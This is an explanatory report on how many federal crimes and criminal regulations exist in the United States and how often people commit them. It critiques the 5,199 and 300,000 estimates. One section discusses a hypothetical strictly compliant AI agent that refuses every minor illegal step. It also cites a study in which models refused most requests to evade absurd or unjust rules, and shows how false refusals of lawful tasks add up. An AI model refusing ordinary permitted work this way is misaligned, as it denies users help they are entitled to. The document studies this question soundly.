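# How many crimes there are and how often ordinary people commit them

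## What it means to count crimes and to measure how often they are committed

American criminal law is spread across federal statutes, federal agency regulations, the codes of fifty states, and city and county ordinances. Nobody keeps a full list. *Revisiting the Explosive Growth of Federal Crimes* (Baker 2008) quotes an American Bar Association task force that found "no conveniently accessible, complete list of federal crimes". Researchers have still produced estimates, including an often-cited figure of 5,199 crimes in the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. Other researchers study how often people commit crimes. The best-known figure for this, three felonies a day, comes from the title of a book by the lawyer Harvey Silverglate.

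A long criminal code doesn't mean that crime is frequent, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a state has a thousand separate fishing offenses, one for each combination of species, season, net and lake, but only one offense for speeding. A resident who never fishes cannot commit any of the fishing offenses, and repealing nine hundred of them would not make her conduct any more lawful. Nearly every driver, however, breaks the speed limit at some point. There would probably be more speeding violations than fishing violations, even though the code contains a thousand times as many fishing offenses.

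The number of offenses does affect how much law a person or a machine would have to check before acting.

### The legal vocabulary

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers given by a statute, and breaking one is a crime only where a statute attaches a criminal penalty. All federal crimes ultimately rest on statutes because, as Baker explains, federal courts cannot create crimes by judicial decision. State courts historically did create crimes this way, and lawyers call these common-law crimes.

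Anyone living in an American city is subject to federal, state and local law. Most prosecutions for theft, assault and drunk driving are under state law, so even a perfect count of federal crimes would miss many of the crimes an ordinary person is likely to commit.

Counting crimes requires distinguishing civil penalties from criminal punishment. A civil penalty is money that an agency or a court makes someone pay without convicting them of a crime. Criminal punishment requires a conviction, based on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and can include prison. The amount of money does not distinguish the two, since a company can pay millions in civil penalties while some crimes carry only a small fine. Some states treat speeding as a minor crime and others as a non-criminal traffic violation, so whether it adds to a count of crimes depends on the state.

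To convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor has to prove every element, meaning every fact that the definition of the crime requires. For example, the U.S. Code's *Postage unpaid on deposited mail matter* (2020), section 1725 of Title 18, applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" leaves unstamped circulars, bills or similar matter in a mailbox to avoid paying postage. The law can apply to ordinary people. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld it against a challenge by civic associations that had been leaving unstamped notices in residents' mailboxes.

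| Element of section 1725 | A similar act that lacks it |
|---|---|
| The person deposits mailable matter such as a statement of account, a circular or a sale bill | Leaving a neighbor's borrowed key in the mailbox |
| Nobody has paid postage on it | Mailing the same flyer with a stamp |
| It goes into a letter box that the Postal Service has established, approved or accepted on a mail route | Sliding the flyer under the front door |
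| The person acts knowingly and willfully | Failing to notice that a flyer has stuck to a stamped letter |
| The person intends to avoid paying lawful postage | Depositing flyers in the belief that the club has prepaid the postage |

The last two rows concern mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", the state of mind that an offense requires. Courts often read "willfully" to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. On that reading, a parent who puts yard-sale notices in twenty mailboxes commits a crime only if they know that doing so is illegal. This makes offending much harder to measure, because it is much easier to record what people did than what they knew.

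Baker describes mens rea requirements as part of nearly all common-law crimes and argues that they matter even more for conduct that is wrong only because the law prohibits it, such as shipping flammable materials without a sticker on the box. People know that murder is wrong without reading a statute, but many would not know that the sticker is required.

A strict-liability crime is one that requires no proof of any state of mind for at least one element. Speeding is the usual example, since a driver is generally guilty even if the speedometer read low. It is hard to tell from the text of statutes alone how common such crimes are. Baker examined the federal crimes Congress enacted from 2000 through 2007 and found that 17 of 91 new criminal statutes specified no mental element. He called the count tentative, partly because it depends on how one divides a statute into crimes. The true share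 could be lower, because courts often read a mental element into statutes that don't specify one, or higher, because a statute may require knowledge of one fact but not of another.

Federal law grades offenses by the maximum prison term they carry, regardless of the actual sentence. Under the U.S. Code's *Sentencing classification of offenses*, a maximum of more than one year makes an offense a felony, in one of five classes from E up to A. A maximum of one year or less, but more than five days, makes it a misdemeanor. An offense with a maximum of "five days or less", or no imprisonment at all, is an infraction (U.S. Code, 2011). Section 1725 authorizes only a fine, so the mailbox offense is an infraction. In 1994, Congress replaced the section's own $300 ceiling with a reference to the general rules on fines. The Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal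 Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* lists the default maximum for an individual as $5,000 for an infraction and $250,000 for a felony.

States draw these lines differently, and some do not count infractions as crimes. A claim about felonies covers far less conduct than a claim about all crimes, and two totals are comparable only if they include the same grades of offense.

A section is a numbered unit of a legal code. Section 1725 creates one crime, but Baker points out that a single statute often contains several, and that people can reasonably disagree about how many. Federal law has no general definition of "crime" to settle the matter. A researcher also can't find every federal crime by reading Title 18, "Crimes and Criminal Procedure", because other criminal provisions are scattered through the other 49 titles of the Code.

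### Prevalence and incidence

Prevalence is the share of people who have committed an offense at least once in a stated period. Incidence is the number of offenses per person in that period.

Take a street with ten adults and watch their mailboxes for a year, assuming that every unstamped flyer meets all the elements of section 1725. Six of the adults deposit none. Three deposit one flyer each. The tenth runs a lawn-care business and deposits 47. Four people out of ten have offended, so the prevalence is 40 percent. There were 50 offenses among ten people, so the incidence is 5 per person. The two numbers are linked:

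incidence = prevalence × average number of offenses per offender

On this street, the incidence of 5 is the prevalence of 0.4 times an average of 12.5 offenses per offender. No one there committed close to five offenses. If the lawn-care owner moves away, prevalence among the remaining nine falls only from 40 percent to 33 percent, but incidence falls from 5 to 0.33. Such averages depend heavily on a few very active people, so a survey that misses them will produce a much lower figure.

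Prevalence also depends on the length of the period. It cannot fall as the period gets longer, because a person who has offended once stays in the count. If every adult committed one offense per decade, prevalence over ten years would be 100 percent, but incidence would be a tenth of an offense per person per year. Evidence that nearly everyone has committed a crime is therefore weak evidence that people commit crimes every day. The claim that people commit three felonies a day is about incidence, and it amounts to 1,095 felonies per person per year.

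Incidence also depends on what counts as one offense. Section 1725 imposes a fine "for each such offense" and concerns matter deposited "in any letter box". If a student puts flyers in 200 letter boxes in an afternoon, that could count as one offense or 200. The text fits 200 better, but someone answering a survey might well report having done it once. The number of crimes in the Code is the same either way.

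Court records don't show how often people commit each crime. As Baker notes, prosecutors choose which statutes to invoke, and they favor some, notably mail fraud and wire fraud, even where another statute might fit better. A crime that never appears in an indictment may be one that nobody commits, or one that people commit constantly but prosecutors don't charge.

### Why the numbers matter for AI agents

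*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer on someone's behalf, should refuse to break the law. It argues for this most strongly in government and other high-stakes settings. A common objection is that ordinary life is full of technical crimes, so an agent that refused to commit any of them would be useless.

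Supporters of the idea accept part of this. O'Keefe and colleagues think it matters much more that an agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and they write that requiring obedience to "literally every law may very well be overly burdensome". In support, they cite a book in which Neil Gorsuch and Janie Nitze argue that there is too much law. But that argument concerns the size of the legal code, and the fishing example shows why size alone cannot establish that obeying every law is burdensome.

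Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, give a better reason to worry about perfect compliance. They argue that it could upset practices that the public and lawmakers quietly accept, because most laws developed with the expectation that they would be only partly enforced. Their example is a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit during a medical emergency. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, similarly compare automated compliance to perfect enforcement, and suggest that for many laws an AI agent should probably obey less than perfectly. How much this matters in practice depends on how often ordinary tasks involve committing a crime, which is an empirical question.

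In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked language models for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of 14,650 such requests. The rules came from landlords, employers and clubs as well as governments, and every request was for help breaking one. The result shows that models often refuse when a user admits to rule-breaking, but like other existing measurements of refusal, it doesn't show how many everyday tasks involve rule-breaking.

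The objection is easier to test with an extreme case, a strictly compliant agent. This is an AI agent that refuses every step it judges to be a crime, however minor or rarely enforced. O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose such an agent, but it is useful because an agent with equally good judgment would refuse less if it had to obey only some criminal laws or could overlook trivial violations.

The definition covers only crimes. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses "unlawful" for a wider range of conduct by AI agents, including breaches of contract and civil law, so an agent that refused to do anything unlawful in that sense would refuse more. The definition also applies to individual steps rather than whole tasks. If asked to get flyers to 200 households, a strictly compliant agent would decline to have them left unstamped in mailboxes, but it could still arrange to mail them or have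 someone slide them under doors.

An agent is not exempt just because it has no hands to deliver the flyers. An earlier version of the mailbox statute mentioned people who aid or assist. A later revision removed the phrase as unnecessary because section 2 of Title 18 already makes such people principals, as guilty as the person who commits the crime. An agent that knowingly planned the route for an illegal flyer drop would risk being guilty too if it were human.

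The qualifier "if it were human" matters because, as Kolt and colleagues note, concepts such as intent do not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. One approach they describe is to hold a system to the rules that would apply to a human in its place. Offenses such as section 1725 require willfulness, so the parent with the yard-sale notices may be innocent because she has never heard of the section. Under this approach, an agent that knows the section and helps her anyway lacks that excuse. The agent might then have to refuse help with acts that are not crimes when its user does them alone, and figures for human offending would understate how often it refuses.

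Estimating how much ordinary activity a strictly compliant agent would refuse takes five steps:

1. Count the offenses at each level of government, to see how much law the agent would have to search.
2. Check common acts against the elements of the offenses that might cover them, including the mental ones.
3. Measure how often people commit those offenses, keeping prevalence and incidence apart.
4. Convert offenses per person into a share of the tasks that people give to agents. Speeding may dominate the human tally, yet nobody can ask an agent that works only on a computer to drive too fast.
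5. Add the agent's mistakes, above all false refusals, where it declines a task that was in fact lawful.

The fifth step can matter more than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 tasks contain a criminal step, and that the agent catches all 10 but also misjudges 2 percent of the 990 lawful tasks. It would refuse about 30 tasks, about 20 of them lawful.

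## Counting the crimes in the United States Code

The 2018 edition of the United States Code has 48,367 sections, most of which create no crime. To count the crimes, researchers have to decide which sections create them and how many each one creates. They have made both decisions in different ways, so the published totals range from about 3,000 to 5,199, and growth in the law explains only part of the difference.

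Sections that create crimes are hard to identify because Congress has no standard wording for them. A section that mentions a fine may impose only a civil penalty. Section 1281 of Title 8, for example, imposes a civil fine on a ship's owner or commander who fails to give immigration officers a complete list of foreign crew members. Section 216 of Title 18 sets criminal punishments for crimes that other sections define, so including it would count the same crimes twice.

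Dividing a section into crimes is more a matter of convention. The federal bank robbery statute, section 2113 of Title 18, also covers extortion, theft, assault, killing a hostage and dealing in property stolen from a bank. A researcher could count the section as one crime or as six.

The counts below cover statutes only. They leave out agency regulations, of which a much-quoted estimate says 300,000 carry criminal penalties.

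### Counts by hand and by keyword

The Justice Department made the only page-by-page count. In the early 1980s, during an effort to pass a new federal criminal code, its Office of Legal Policy went through the entire United States Code, then about 23,000 printed pages, and counted about 3,000 crimes. The office published neither the count nor its criteria. Baker (2004), in *Measuring the Explosive Growth of Federal Crime Legislation*, got the criteria by telephone from Ronald Gainer, who had been responsible for the work. When a statute listed several acts, the reviewers counted each one separately if they were crimes at common law, such as theft and burglary, and otherwise counted them together as one crime.

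Under that rule, the bank robbery section contains several crimes, because robbery, theft and assault are all common-law crimes. A section that bans importing, exporting or selling tiger products contains one crime.

In 1998 a task force of the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organization, decided that rereading the whole Code was too large a job. Instead, it searched Westlaw, a legal database, for "fine", "imprison" and their variants. It counted sections because it wanted to measure growth. Baker, who sat on the task force, explains that its growth charts use 1,020 sections. They omit 414 sections that Congress placed in Title 18 when it recodified that title in 1948, because these would have looked like many new laws passed at once. The task force's full list, with duplicates removed, contains 1,398 sections.

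Baker's own figure of more than 4,000 crimes is an extrapolation. The task force had found that more than a quarter of the sections enacted since the Civil War dated from 1980 to 1996. If new sections make up a quarter of the total, the older ones make up three quarters, so the total has grown by a third:

3,000 × 4/3 = 4,000

Congress went on creating crimes after that, so Baker concluded that the true number was above 4,000.

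That quarter, however, is a share of the 1,020 sections in the growth charts, which omit 414 others. Including those gives about 255 new sections and roughly 1,180 older ones, or 22 percent growth. The same method then gives about 3,650 crimes, close to a more cautious figure of at least 3,500 that Baker reached by updating the Buffalo Criminal Law Center's separate count of about 3,300 provisions. Both calculations also assume that new sections contain as many crimes, on average, as old ones.

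Four years later Baker added 452 crimes that Congress had created from 2000 through 2007, for a total of at least 4,450. Any error in the old total carries over to the new one. The search for the newer crimes was better, though, because it also covered amendments, which can add a crime to an existing section without using the words "fine" or "imprison". Amendments accounted for 173 of the 452.

Many of these crimes concern terrorism, aircraft and nuclear security, the protection of soldiers and federal officers, or the sexual exploitation of children. Of the 67 new sections and subsections that Baker found for 1997 through 2003, 24 were environmental. Most people are as unlikely to commit some of the additions, such as conspiring to sabotage a nuclear plant, as someone who never fishes is to commit the fishing offenses.

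### The 2022 algorithm

The figure of 5,199 comes from *Count the Code* (Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022), a joint project of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that has long campaigned against the growth of criminal law. The researchers downloaded the editions of the Code from 1994 to 2019, converted them to plain text, and removed tables of contents, references and other clerical matter. They then used a computer program to flag every section that contained at least one search term.

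Canaparo and colleagues spent most of their effort choosing search terms. They started with the task force's two words, "fine" and "imprison", and added "punish" and "violate". To test a term, they read a random sample of 100 sections containing it. Only 28 of the 100 sections with "fine" or a variant created a crime. One of the others was about accepting works of "fine art" for the Capitol. For "violate", only 7 of the 100 sections created a crime. When they searched for any of "fine", "imprison" and "punish", about 80 out of 100 sections did, but the results still included many sections on criminal procedure.

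They therefore switched from single words to phrases. They began with ten and added two more after reading the sections that contained any of the ten.

| What the phrase mentions | Search phrases |
|---|---|
| A fine | "be fined not more than"; "shall be fined"; "be punished by a fine" |
| Prison or death | "imprisoned not more than"; "imprisoned for not more than"; "imprisonment for not more than"; "sentenced to imprisonment or death" |
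| A fine and prison | "shall be fined or imprisoned"; "be fined under this title or imprisoned"; "shall be fined under this title, imprisoned" |
| Guilt or punishment in general | "shall be guilty of"; "shall be punished" |

Two of the twelve phrases are redundant because any section with "shall be fined or imprisoned" or "shall be fined under this title, imprisoned" also contains "shall be fined".

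Canaparo and colleagues checked the final list with two random samples. Of 100 sections that the program had flagged, 98 created a crime and two created civil penalties. Of 100 that it had not flagged, none created a crime. The program flagged 1,510 sections in all, about 3 percent of the Code. If 2 percent of those are false positives, the total is about 30 sections too high.

"Count the Code" estimates the number of crimes from random samples of the flagged sections, in which the crimes were counted by hand. The average was about three per section in Title 18 and about four elsewhere. Multiplying these averages by the number of flagged sections gave 5,199 crimes. The four-digit figure is misleadingly precise, because it is an estimate from a sample and the paper gives neither the sample's size nor a margin of error. Some statutes created more than 20 crimes each, according to the paper,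 and one or two of those in a small sample would noticeably raise the average.

### How many crimes one section holds

For the hand count, Canaparo and colleagues used the criteria in the appendix to Baker's 2004 report:

- Each traditional or common-law crime counts separately, even if several appear in the same section.
- Several non-traditional crimes, or variations on a traditional crime such as forgery, count as one if they appear together in a section or subsection.
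- Similar non-traditional crimes in separate sections or subsections count separately.

Section 1519 of Title 18, for example, applies to anyone who alters, destroys, mutilates, conceals, covers up, falsifies or makes a false entry in a record to obstruct a federal investigation. Shredding a document is not in itself a common-law crime. Falsifying one resembles forgery, but forgery counts as a variation under the criteria. All seven acts appear together in one undivided section, so it should count as one crime.

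The appendix counts it as seven offenses, one for each verb. Arianne Ellerbe, the researcher who compiled the appendix, seems often to have counted verbs this way despite the stated criteria. Baker acknowledged the difficulty, writing that section 9573 of Title 20, on disclosing, publishing or using confidential student data, could count as one offense or as many as three. The appendix counts three.

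Counting each verb in a statute as a separate crime produces large numbers. The appendix finds twelve forbidden acts in the statute on chemical weapons, including developing, stockpiling and using them. It multiplies these by five, because a person can commit each act, assist it, induce it, attempt it or conspire to do it, and gets 60 crimes. By similar reasoning it finds 68 crimes in section 1993 of Title 18, on terrorist attacks against mass transportation. Congress enacted that section in 2001, but the later report by Baker counts only 28 new federal crimes for that whole year, even though the two reports' stated criteria differ only slightly.

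The total depends heavily on the choice of average. The appendix found 600 crimes in 128 new or amended provisions, or 4.69 per provision. The later report found 279 crimes in 91 entirely new statutes, or 3.07 per statute. The table applies each average to the same 1,510 sections.

| Basis for the average | Crimes per section | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| Every section counts once | 1 | 1,510 |
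| Baker, new statutes, 2000–2007 | 3.07 | about 4,600 |
| Canaparo and colleagues | 3.44 | 5,199 |
| Baker, new and amended provisions, 1997–2003 | 4.69 | about 7,100 |

The estimate of 7,100 crimes depends heavily on three statutes. The chemical weapons statute, the mass transportation statute and a statute on destroying property to prevent its seizure together account for 158 of the 600 crimes. Without them, the average falls to 3.5 and the implied total to about 5,300. Baker's averages also represent the whole Code imperfectly, because they cover only recent laws and, for an amended section, only the crimes the amendment added.

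5,199 is a reasonable total for this way of counting, but someone counting differently could defend a total thousands higher or lower. The number of sections is more useful for finding out how much law there is to check, because counting sections doesn't require deciding whether shredding a file and falsifying it are different crimes.

### What the search may have missed

The number of sections has its own uncertainty. Canaparo and colleagues found no crimes in 100 unflagged sections, but a sample of that size could easily miss something rare. Suppose that 3 percent of all unflagged sections created a crime. The chance of drawing 100 at random and finding none would be:

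0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The check therefore shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that no more than about 3 percent of unflagged sections create crimes. That means as many as 1,400 of the roughly 46,900 unflagged sections could create crimes, which would nearly double the total of 1,510 sections. An earlier check, using the first ten phrases, also found no crimes in 100 unflagged sections. Pooling the two checks lowers the upper limit to about 1.5 percent, or 700 sections, which would add about 2,400 crimes at 3.44 crimes per section.

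These are upper limits, and the real number of missed sections could be far lower. It is probably not zero, because the mailbox offense appears to have been missed. Section 1725 provides that the offender "shall for each such offense be fined under this title". The words "for each such offense" separate "shall" from "be fined", and none of the twelve phrases appears in the section, so a program that searches for them exactly as listed would miss it.

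The bar association's list also suggests that the program missed some sections. The list had 1,398 sections at the end of 1996, while the program flagged 1,342 for that year. The comparison is rough because the task force combined its keyword search with a list from the U.S. Sentencing Commission and may have included sections that create no crime of their own. But Gainer told Baker that computer searches would consistently undercount crimes, which was why the Justice Department had read the Code by hand.

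Canaparo and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a different comparison. They added the 1,020 sections in the task force's growth charts to 128 from Baker's 2004 report and 91 from his 2008 report to get 1,239 by 2007. Their program had flagged 1,413 for that year, and they took the higher number as support for its accuracy. But the 128 provisions include amendments to existing sections, Baker's two reports both cover 2000 through 2003, and the 1,020 omits the sections from 1948. Canaparo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the right starting figure might be 1,398 but say that this doesn't matter for their purposes. It matters for this comparison because 1,398 is almost as high as 1,413 before adding any of the crimes that Congress created in the following eleven years.

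### How fast the number has grown

Canaparo and colleagues report that the number of sections creating a crime rose by 36 percent, from 1,111 in 1994 to 1,510 in 2019. They also report that the number of crimes rose from 3,825 to 5,199. The second comparison may look like separate evidence of growth, but it contains no new information:

3,825 ÷ 1,111 = 3.44

5,199 ÷ 1,510 = 3.44

The number of crimes per section is the same in both years, so the number of crimes grows by the same percentage as the number of sections. Canaparo and colleagues caution other researchers against applying their averages to other editions of the Code, because Congress may have split or merged sections or changed how it drafts them. Their estimate for 1994 has the same problem. A constant ratio also misses any crime that Congress adds to a section that already had one, as many amendments do.

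*Counting the Code* (McLaughlin and Palagashvili 2023), a summary by two of the same researchers, compares the Justice Department's count of 3,000 crimes in 1982 with the 5,199 in 2019 and reports an increase of 73 percent, while noting that the methods differ. The difference is serious, because the 1982 count comes from people reading every page and the 2019 count from a phrase search multiplied by a sample average. The Justice Department also had its own rule for dividing a section into crimes, which Baker thought would produce far fewer per section than his appendix did. Some of the increase is surely new law, but nobody can tell how much without applying one method to both editions of the Code.

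Even the growth in sections is doubtful, because most of it happened in two years. The program flagged 132 more sections in 1995 than in 1994, and another 99 in 1996. Those 231 sections are 58 percent of the 399 added over the whole period, and the other 168 were added over the remaining 23 years. The large crime bill that Congress passed in 1994 cannot explain the jump, because the 1994 edition, where the series starts, already includes it.

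Canaparo and colleagues attribute the jump to other legislation. For 1995, they name the Sex Crimes Against Children Prevention Act as the likely largest contributor, which they describe as increasing penalties for several kinds of conduct. But a longer sentence for an existing crime should not add a section to the count, since that section already created a crime. For 1996, the laws they suggest include the Economic Espionage Act and the Church Arson Prevention Act, whose offenses are in Title 18, but about 72 of the 99 additional sections are in Title 42, which covers public health and welfare.

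The bar association's figures make the legislative explanation even harder to accept. Its task force dated sections by when Congress enacted them and, by Baker's calculation, found roughly 122 new ones from 1990 through 1996, a period of seven years. The program shows nearly twice as many in two years. The task force's search missed some crimes, but it would have had to miss a great many to explain the difference.

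New law probably explains only part of the jump. Congress may have reworded old penalty clauses so that they matched the search phrases, or the 1994 files, the oldest in the series, may have been incomplete or formatted differently. The data are online, so someone could settle the question by checking when each of the 231 sections became a crime.

After 1996 the number of sections grew much more slowly, by 12.5 percent in 23 years, or about half a percent per year. The counts for this period also fit better with other evidence. From the end of 1996 to the end of 2003 the program shows a net increase of 44 sections, while Baker found 67 new ones by the task force's criteria. Repeals and differences in the search terms could account for the gap.

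The yearly figures in *Count the Code* show an increase from 1,413 criminal sections in 2007 to 1,509 in 2018, or about 9 per year. Canaparo and colleagues also write that Congress added about 25 per year in the eleven years after Baker's second report, but they get this faster rate by mixing methods. They subtract the flawed total of 1,239 from their own 1,510.

### A proposed official list

The *Count the Crimes to Cut Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give the Attorney General one year to send Congress a list of all criminal statutory offenses, with the elements, possible penalty and mens rea requirement for each. The list would also show how many prosecutions the Justice Department had brought for each offense in each of the previous 15 years. Thirty-five agencies would prepare similar lists of their criminal regulatory offenses, going beyond the annual reports that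 Executive Order 14294 already requires. Within two years, the department and the agencies would have to post free public indexes of the offenses on their websites.

The work would be fairly cheap. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2159, Count the Crimes to Cut Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the Justice Department $7 million over 2026 to 2031 and require 35 attorneys at $185,000 each. The attorneys would cost about $6.5 million per year, so the estimate amounts to roughly one year of their work. The bill authorizes no money for it.

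An official list would not by itself settle how many federal crimes there are. The bill defines a criminal statutory offense only as "a criminal offense under a Federal statute", so the department would have to decide whether section 1519 is one offense or seven. But it would also have to list the elements of each offense, which would show how it had divided every section. Researchers who disagreed could regroup the entries and recount, which they cannot do with the Justice Department's count from the 1980s. The prosecution figures would also show which offenses federal prosecutors had not charged in 15 years, but not how often people had committed them.

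The bill has support in both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, brought it up on December 1, 2025, under suspension of the rules, a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Count the Crimes to Cut Act*, 2025). The House passed it that day. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it by voice vote in March 2026, according to *Senator Coons celebrates advancement of Count the Crimes to Cut Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). The committee reported it without amendment on April 14, 2026, which put it on the calendar for the full Senate. News coverage since June 2026 shows no sign of a Senate vote. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

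## Counting the federal regulations that carry criminal penalties

Federal agencies write far more rules than Congress does, and breaking many of those rules is a crime. The usual estimate is that 300,000 federal regulations carry criminal penalties. That would be nearly 58 times the 5,199 crimes that Canaparo and colleagues estimated in the United States Code. The 300,000 figure goes back to remarks one lawyer made in or before 1991. Better evidence began to appear in spring 2026, when agencies published lists of their criminal regulations under a presidential order, but they did not all count the same thing.

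### How a regulation becomes a crime

In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to make it a crime to break an agency's regulations. The case, *United States v. Grimaud*, was about grazing sheep on a federal forest reserve without a permit.

Some statutes that attach criminal penalties to regulations are very broad. Section 1733 of Title 43, on public lands, applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully violates any such regulation", meaning any regulation under the same act. Breaking a rule about campfires or litter on those lands can therefore lead to up to twelve months in prison, even if the rule includes no penalty.

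In other cases the connection takes several steps. Larkin and Seibler's *Taking Stock of Federal Regulatory Crimes* (2017) cites an example from a Twitter account about odd federal crimes: selling "spaghetti sauce with meat" that is less than 6 percent meat. Suppose a small company sells a sauce with 5 percent meat.

1. Section 319.307 of Title 9 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of agency rules, requires at least 6 percent meat in a product with that name.
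2. The federal meat inspection statute treats a product as misbranded if its name has an official standard and the product does not meet it.
3. Section 610 of Title 21 of the United States Code prohibits selling misbranded meat products.
4. Section 676 of the same title punishes the sale with up to a year in prison, or up to three years if the seller intended to defraud.

Section 676 requires intent only for the longer sentence, so the company might be guilty of the basic misdemeanor even if nobody there knew the sauce had too little meat.

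The spaghetti regulation contains no criminal penalties, which are in separate statutes that do not refer to spaghetti. GianCarlo Canaparo told a Senate committee in May 2025 that "you need to consult at least two provisions of law to identify regulatory crimes", according to Reason's *The Federal Government's 175,000 Pages of Regulations*. He gave the example of a rule that Swiss cheese must have holes throughout.

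The method that Canaparo and colleagues used for statutes therefore doesn't work for regulations. Their program searched for penalty phrases such as "shall be fined", and the spaghetti sauce rule has none.

Even someone who traced every connection would have to decide what to count. The rule for chili con carne, in the same part of Title 9, requires at least 40 percent meat. It also limits how much of that meat can come from the head, cheek or heart, and how much cereal and other binder the mixture can contain. The number of crimes in the sauce and chili rules depends on the unit:

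| Unit | Crimes | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 1 | Selling either product is the same offense, selling misbranded meat |
| Regulation | 2 | Sauce and chili each have their own standard |
| Duty | 4 | The sauce rule sets one limit and the chili rule sets three |

All of these answers are reasonable. Part 319 has dozens of other product standards, and each new one adds to the number of regulations and duties, while the number of statutes stays at one. A chili maker needs to know the duties, because a product that meets two of the limits but fails the third is still illegal. Someone studying how many kinds of wrongdoing Congress has chosen to punish would do better to count statutes.

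### The estimate of 300,000

The earliest printed source that Larkin and Seibler cite for the figure is law professor John Coffee's article *Does "Unlawful" Mean "Criminal"?* (1991), which argued that the line between civil and criminal law was disappearing. Larkin and Seibler say that Coffee cited remarks by Stanley Arkin, a practicing criminal lawyer, for the number of regulations, but they report no method behind the remarks. We can't check Arkin's estimate without knowing how he reached it and whether he meant whole regulations or the duties inside them.

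Larkin and Seibler's main text presents the number as the result of a group's attempt to count federal crimes in the 1990s, which makes it look firmer than it is. They mention Coffee and Arkin only in an endnote.

Others have repeated the figure in different words. In December 2011 Edwin Meese, attorney general under Ronald Reagan, told a U.S. House panel that there were "over 300,000" such regulations, according to a press report quoted in Simple Justice's *Congress Comfortably Numb* (2011). His written testimony for the same hearing, which the Heritage Foundation published as *Principles for Revising the Criminal Code*, refers only to "thousands of offenses defined in regulations". At a House hearing in October 2013, a speaker used the figure "as many as 300,000" to calculate that regulatory crimes outnumbered statutory ones by 67 to 1. A year later John Malcolm, in the Heritage Foundation's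 *Criminal Law and the Administrative State*, called more than 300,000 a conservative estimate but acknowledged that nobody knew the number.

Some versions also changed the meaning. The Washington Times (2016) referred to "more than 300,000 federal criminal laws", which drops the distinction between statutes and regulations. The Texas Public Policy Foundation gave the figure as the total in 2008, 17 years after Coffee's article. According to Reason, Neil Gorsuch and Janie Nitze wrote in their 2024 book that there were "at least 300,000".

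The same number has served as both a maximum and a minimum. It has also stayed the same for more than three decades while agencies kept writing rules, so if it was right in 1991, it is probably too low now.

The size of the Code of Federal Regulations offers a rough check. The White House's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) puts it at more than 175,000 pages and 48,000 sections. On those figures, 300,000 crimes would mean about 1.7 per page and 6 per section:

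300,000 ÷ 175,000 ≈ 1.7

300,000 ÷ 48,000 ≈ 6.3

The figure of 300,000 is impossible if "regulation" means a section, because there are far fewer sections than that in total. It is easier to believe if "regulation" means a duty, since a single paragraph of the chili rule contains at least three duties.

The order's count of sections may be wrong, however. It is suspiciously close to the 48,367 sections in the United States Code, and it would make the average section of the regulations more than three and a half pages long, while the spaghetti sauce rule is one sentence.

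### The estimate of 10,000

The American Bar Association task force that also listed federal criminal statutes gave a much lower figure. In the task force's 1998 report, *The Federalization of Criminal Law*, Strazzella wrote that "Nearly 10,000 regulations mention some sort of sanction". Many of those sanctions were clearly criminal, but many others were civil, so the figure overstates the number of regulations whose own text includes criminal penalties.

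Strazzella adds in a footnote that the great majority of these regulations explain how a general crime such as perjury applies to a particular subject. For example, a regulation might set out an application form and state that lying on it is perjury. Ten such regulations would add ten to the count, even though Congress prohibited perjury only once.

Counting only regulations that mention a sanction also leaves out those, like the sauce rule, that a separate statute makes criminal, which lowers the figure, possibly by a lot. Without knowing the size of each error, one can't tell whether 10,000 overstates or understates the number of regulations that prosecutors could enforce.

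Later writers made the figure sound more precise. Baker (1999), in *Testimony of John S. Baker, Jr*, told a Senate committee that nearly 10,000 regulations "carry some sort of criminal or civil penalty", and Larkin and Seibler use almost the same words. The task force's wording describes a different group of regulations, because a rule can carry a penalty without mentioning one, as the sauce rule does. Baker wrote in his 2004 report that there is no accurate count partly because federal law does not clearly separate crimes from regulatory violations.

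The 10,000 and 300,000 figures are a poor guide to the range of expert opinion, because the lower one refers to regulations that mention criminal penalties and the higher one is an unexplained estimate of how many regulations prosecutors can enforce.

### The executive order

On May 9, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their criminal regulations. Section 3 of the order defines a criminal regulatory offense as "a Federal regulation that is enforceable by a criminal penalty". The sauce rule fits this definition even though no penalty appears in its text. But the definition does not make clear whether the chili rule counts as one offense or three.

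Each agency head had a year to list every such offense that the agency or the Justice Department could enforce and send the list to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president. The list had to include the range of possible penalties and the mens rea for each offense. Agencies also have to post their lists online and update them at least once a year.

Section 8 exempts the enforcement of immigration law and of laws and regulations on national security or defense. An agency could reasonably read this to cover some export controls, which penalize sending certain goods or technology abroad without permission. Any total based on the lists could therefore leave out whole areas of criminal regulation.

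An offense left off an agency's list is still a crime, because the underlying statute and regulation stay in force. The order strongly discourages prosecutors from enforcing unlisted offenses, and the attorney general has to consider the omission before opening a case. But section 9 prevents defendants from using the order to claim any legal right against the government. A strictly compliant agent would therefore still have to obey an unlisted regulation.

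This gives agencies a reason to make their lists long. An agency that thinks it might someday want to use a rule can list it with little effort and avoid an argument later. But a complete list takes more work, and an agency may not remember that a rule it has never used carries a criminal penalty.

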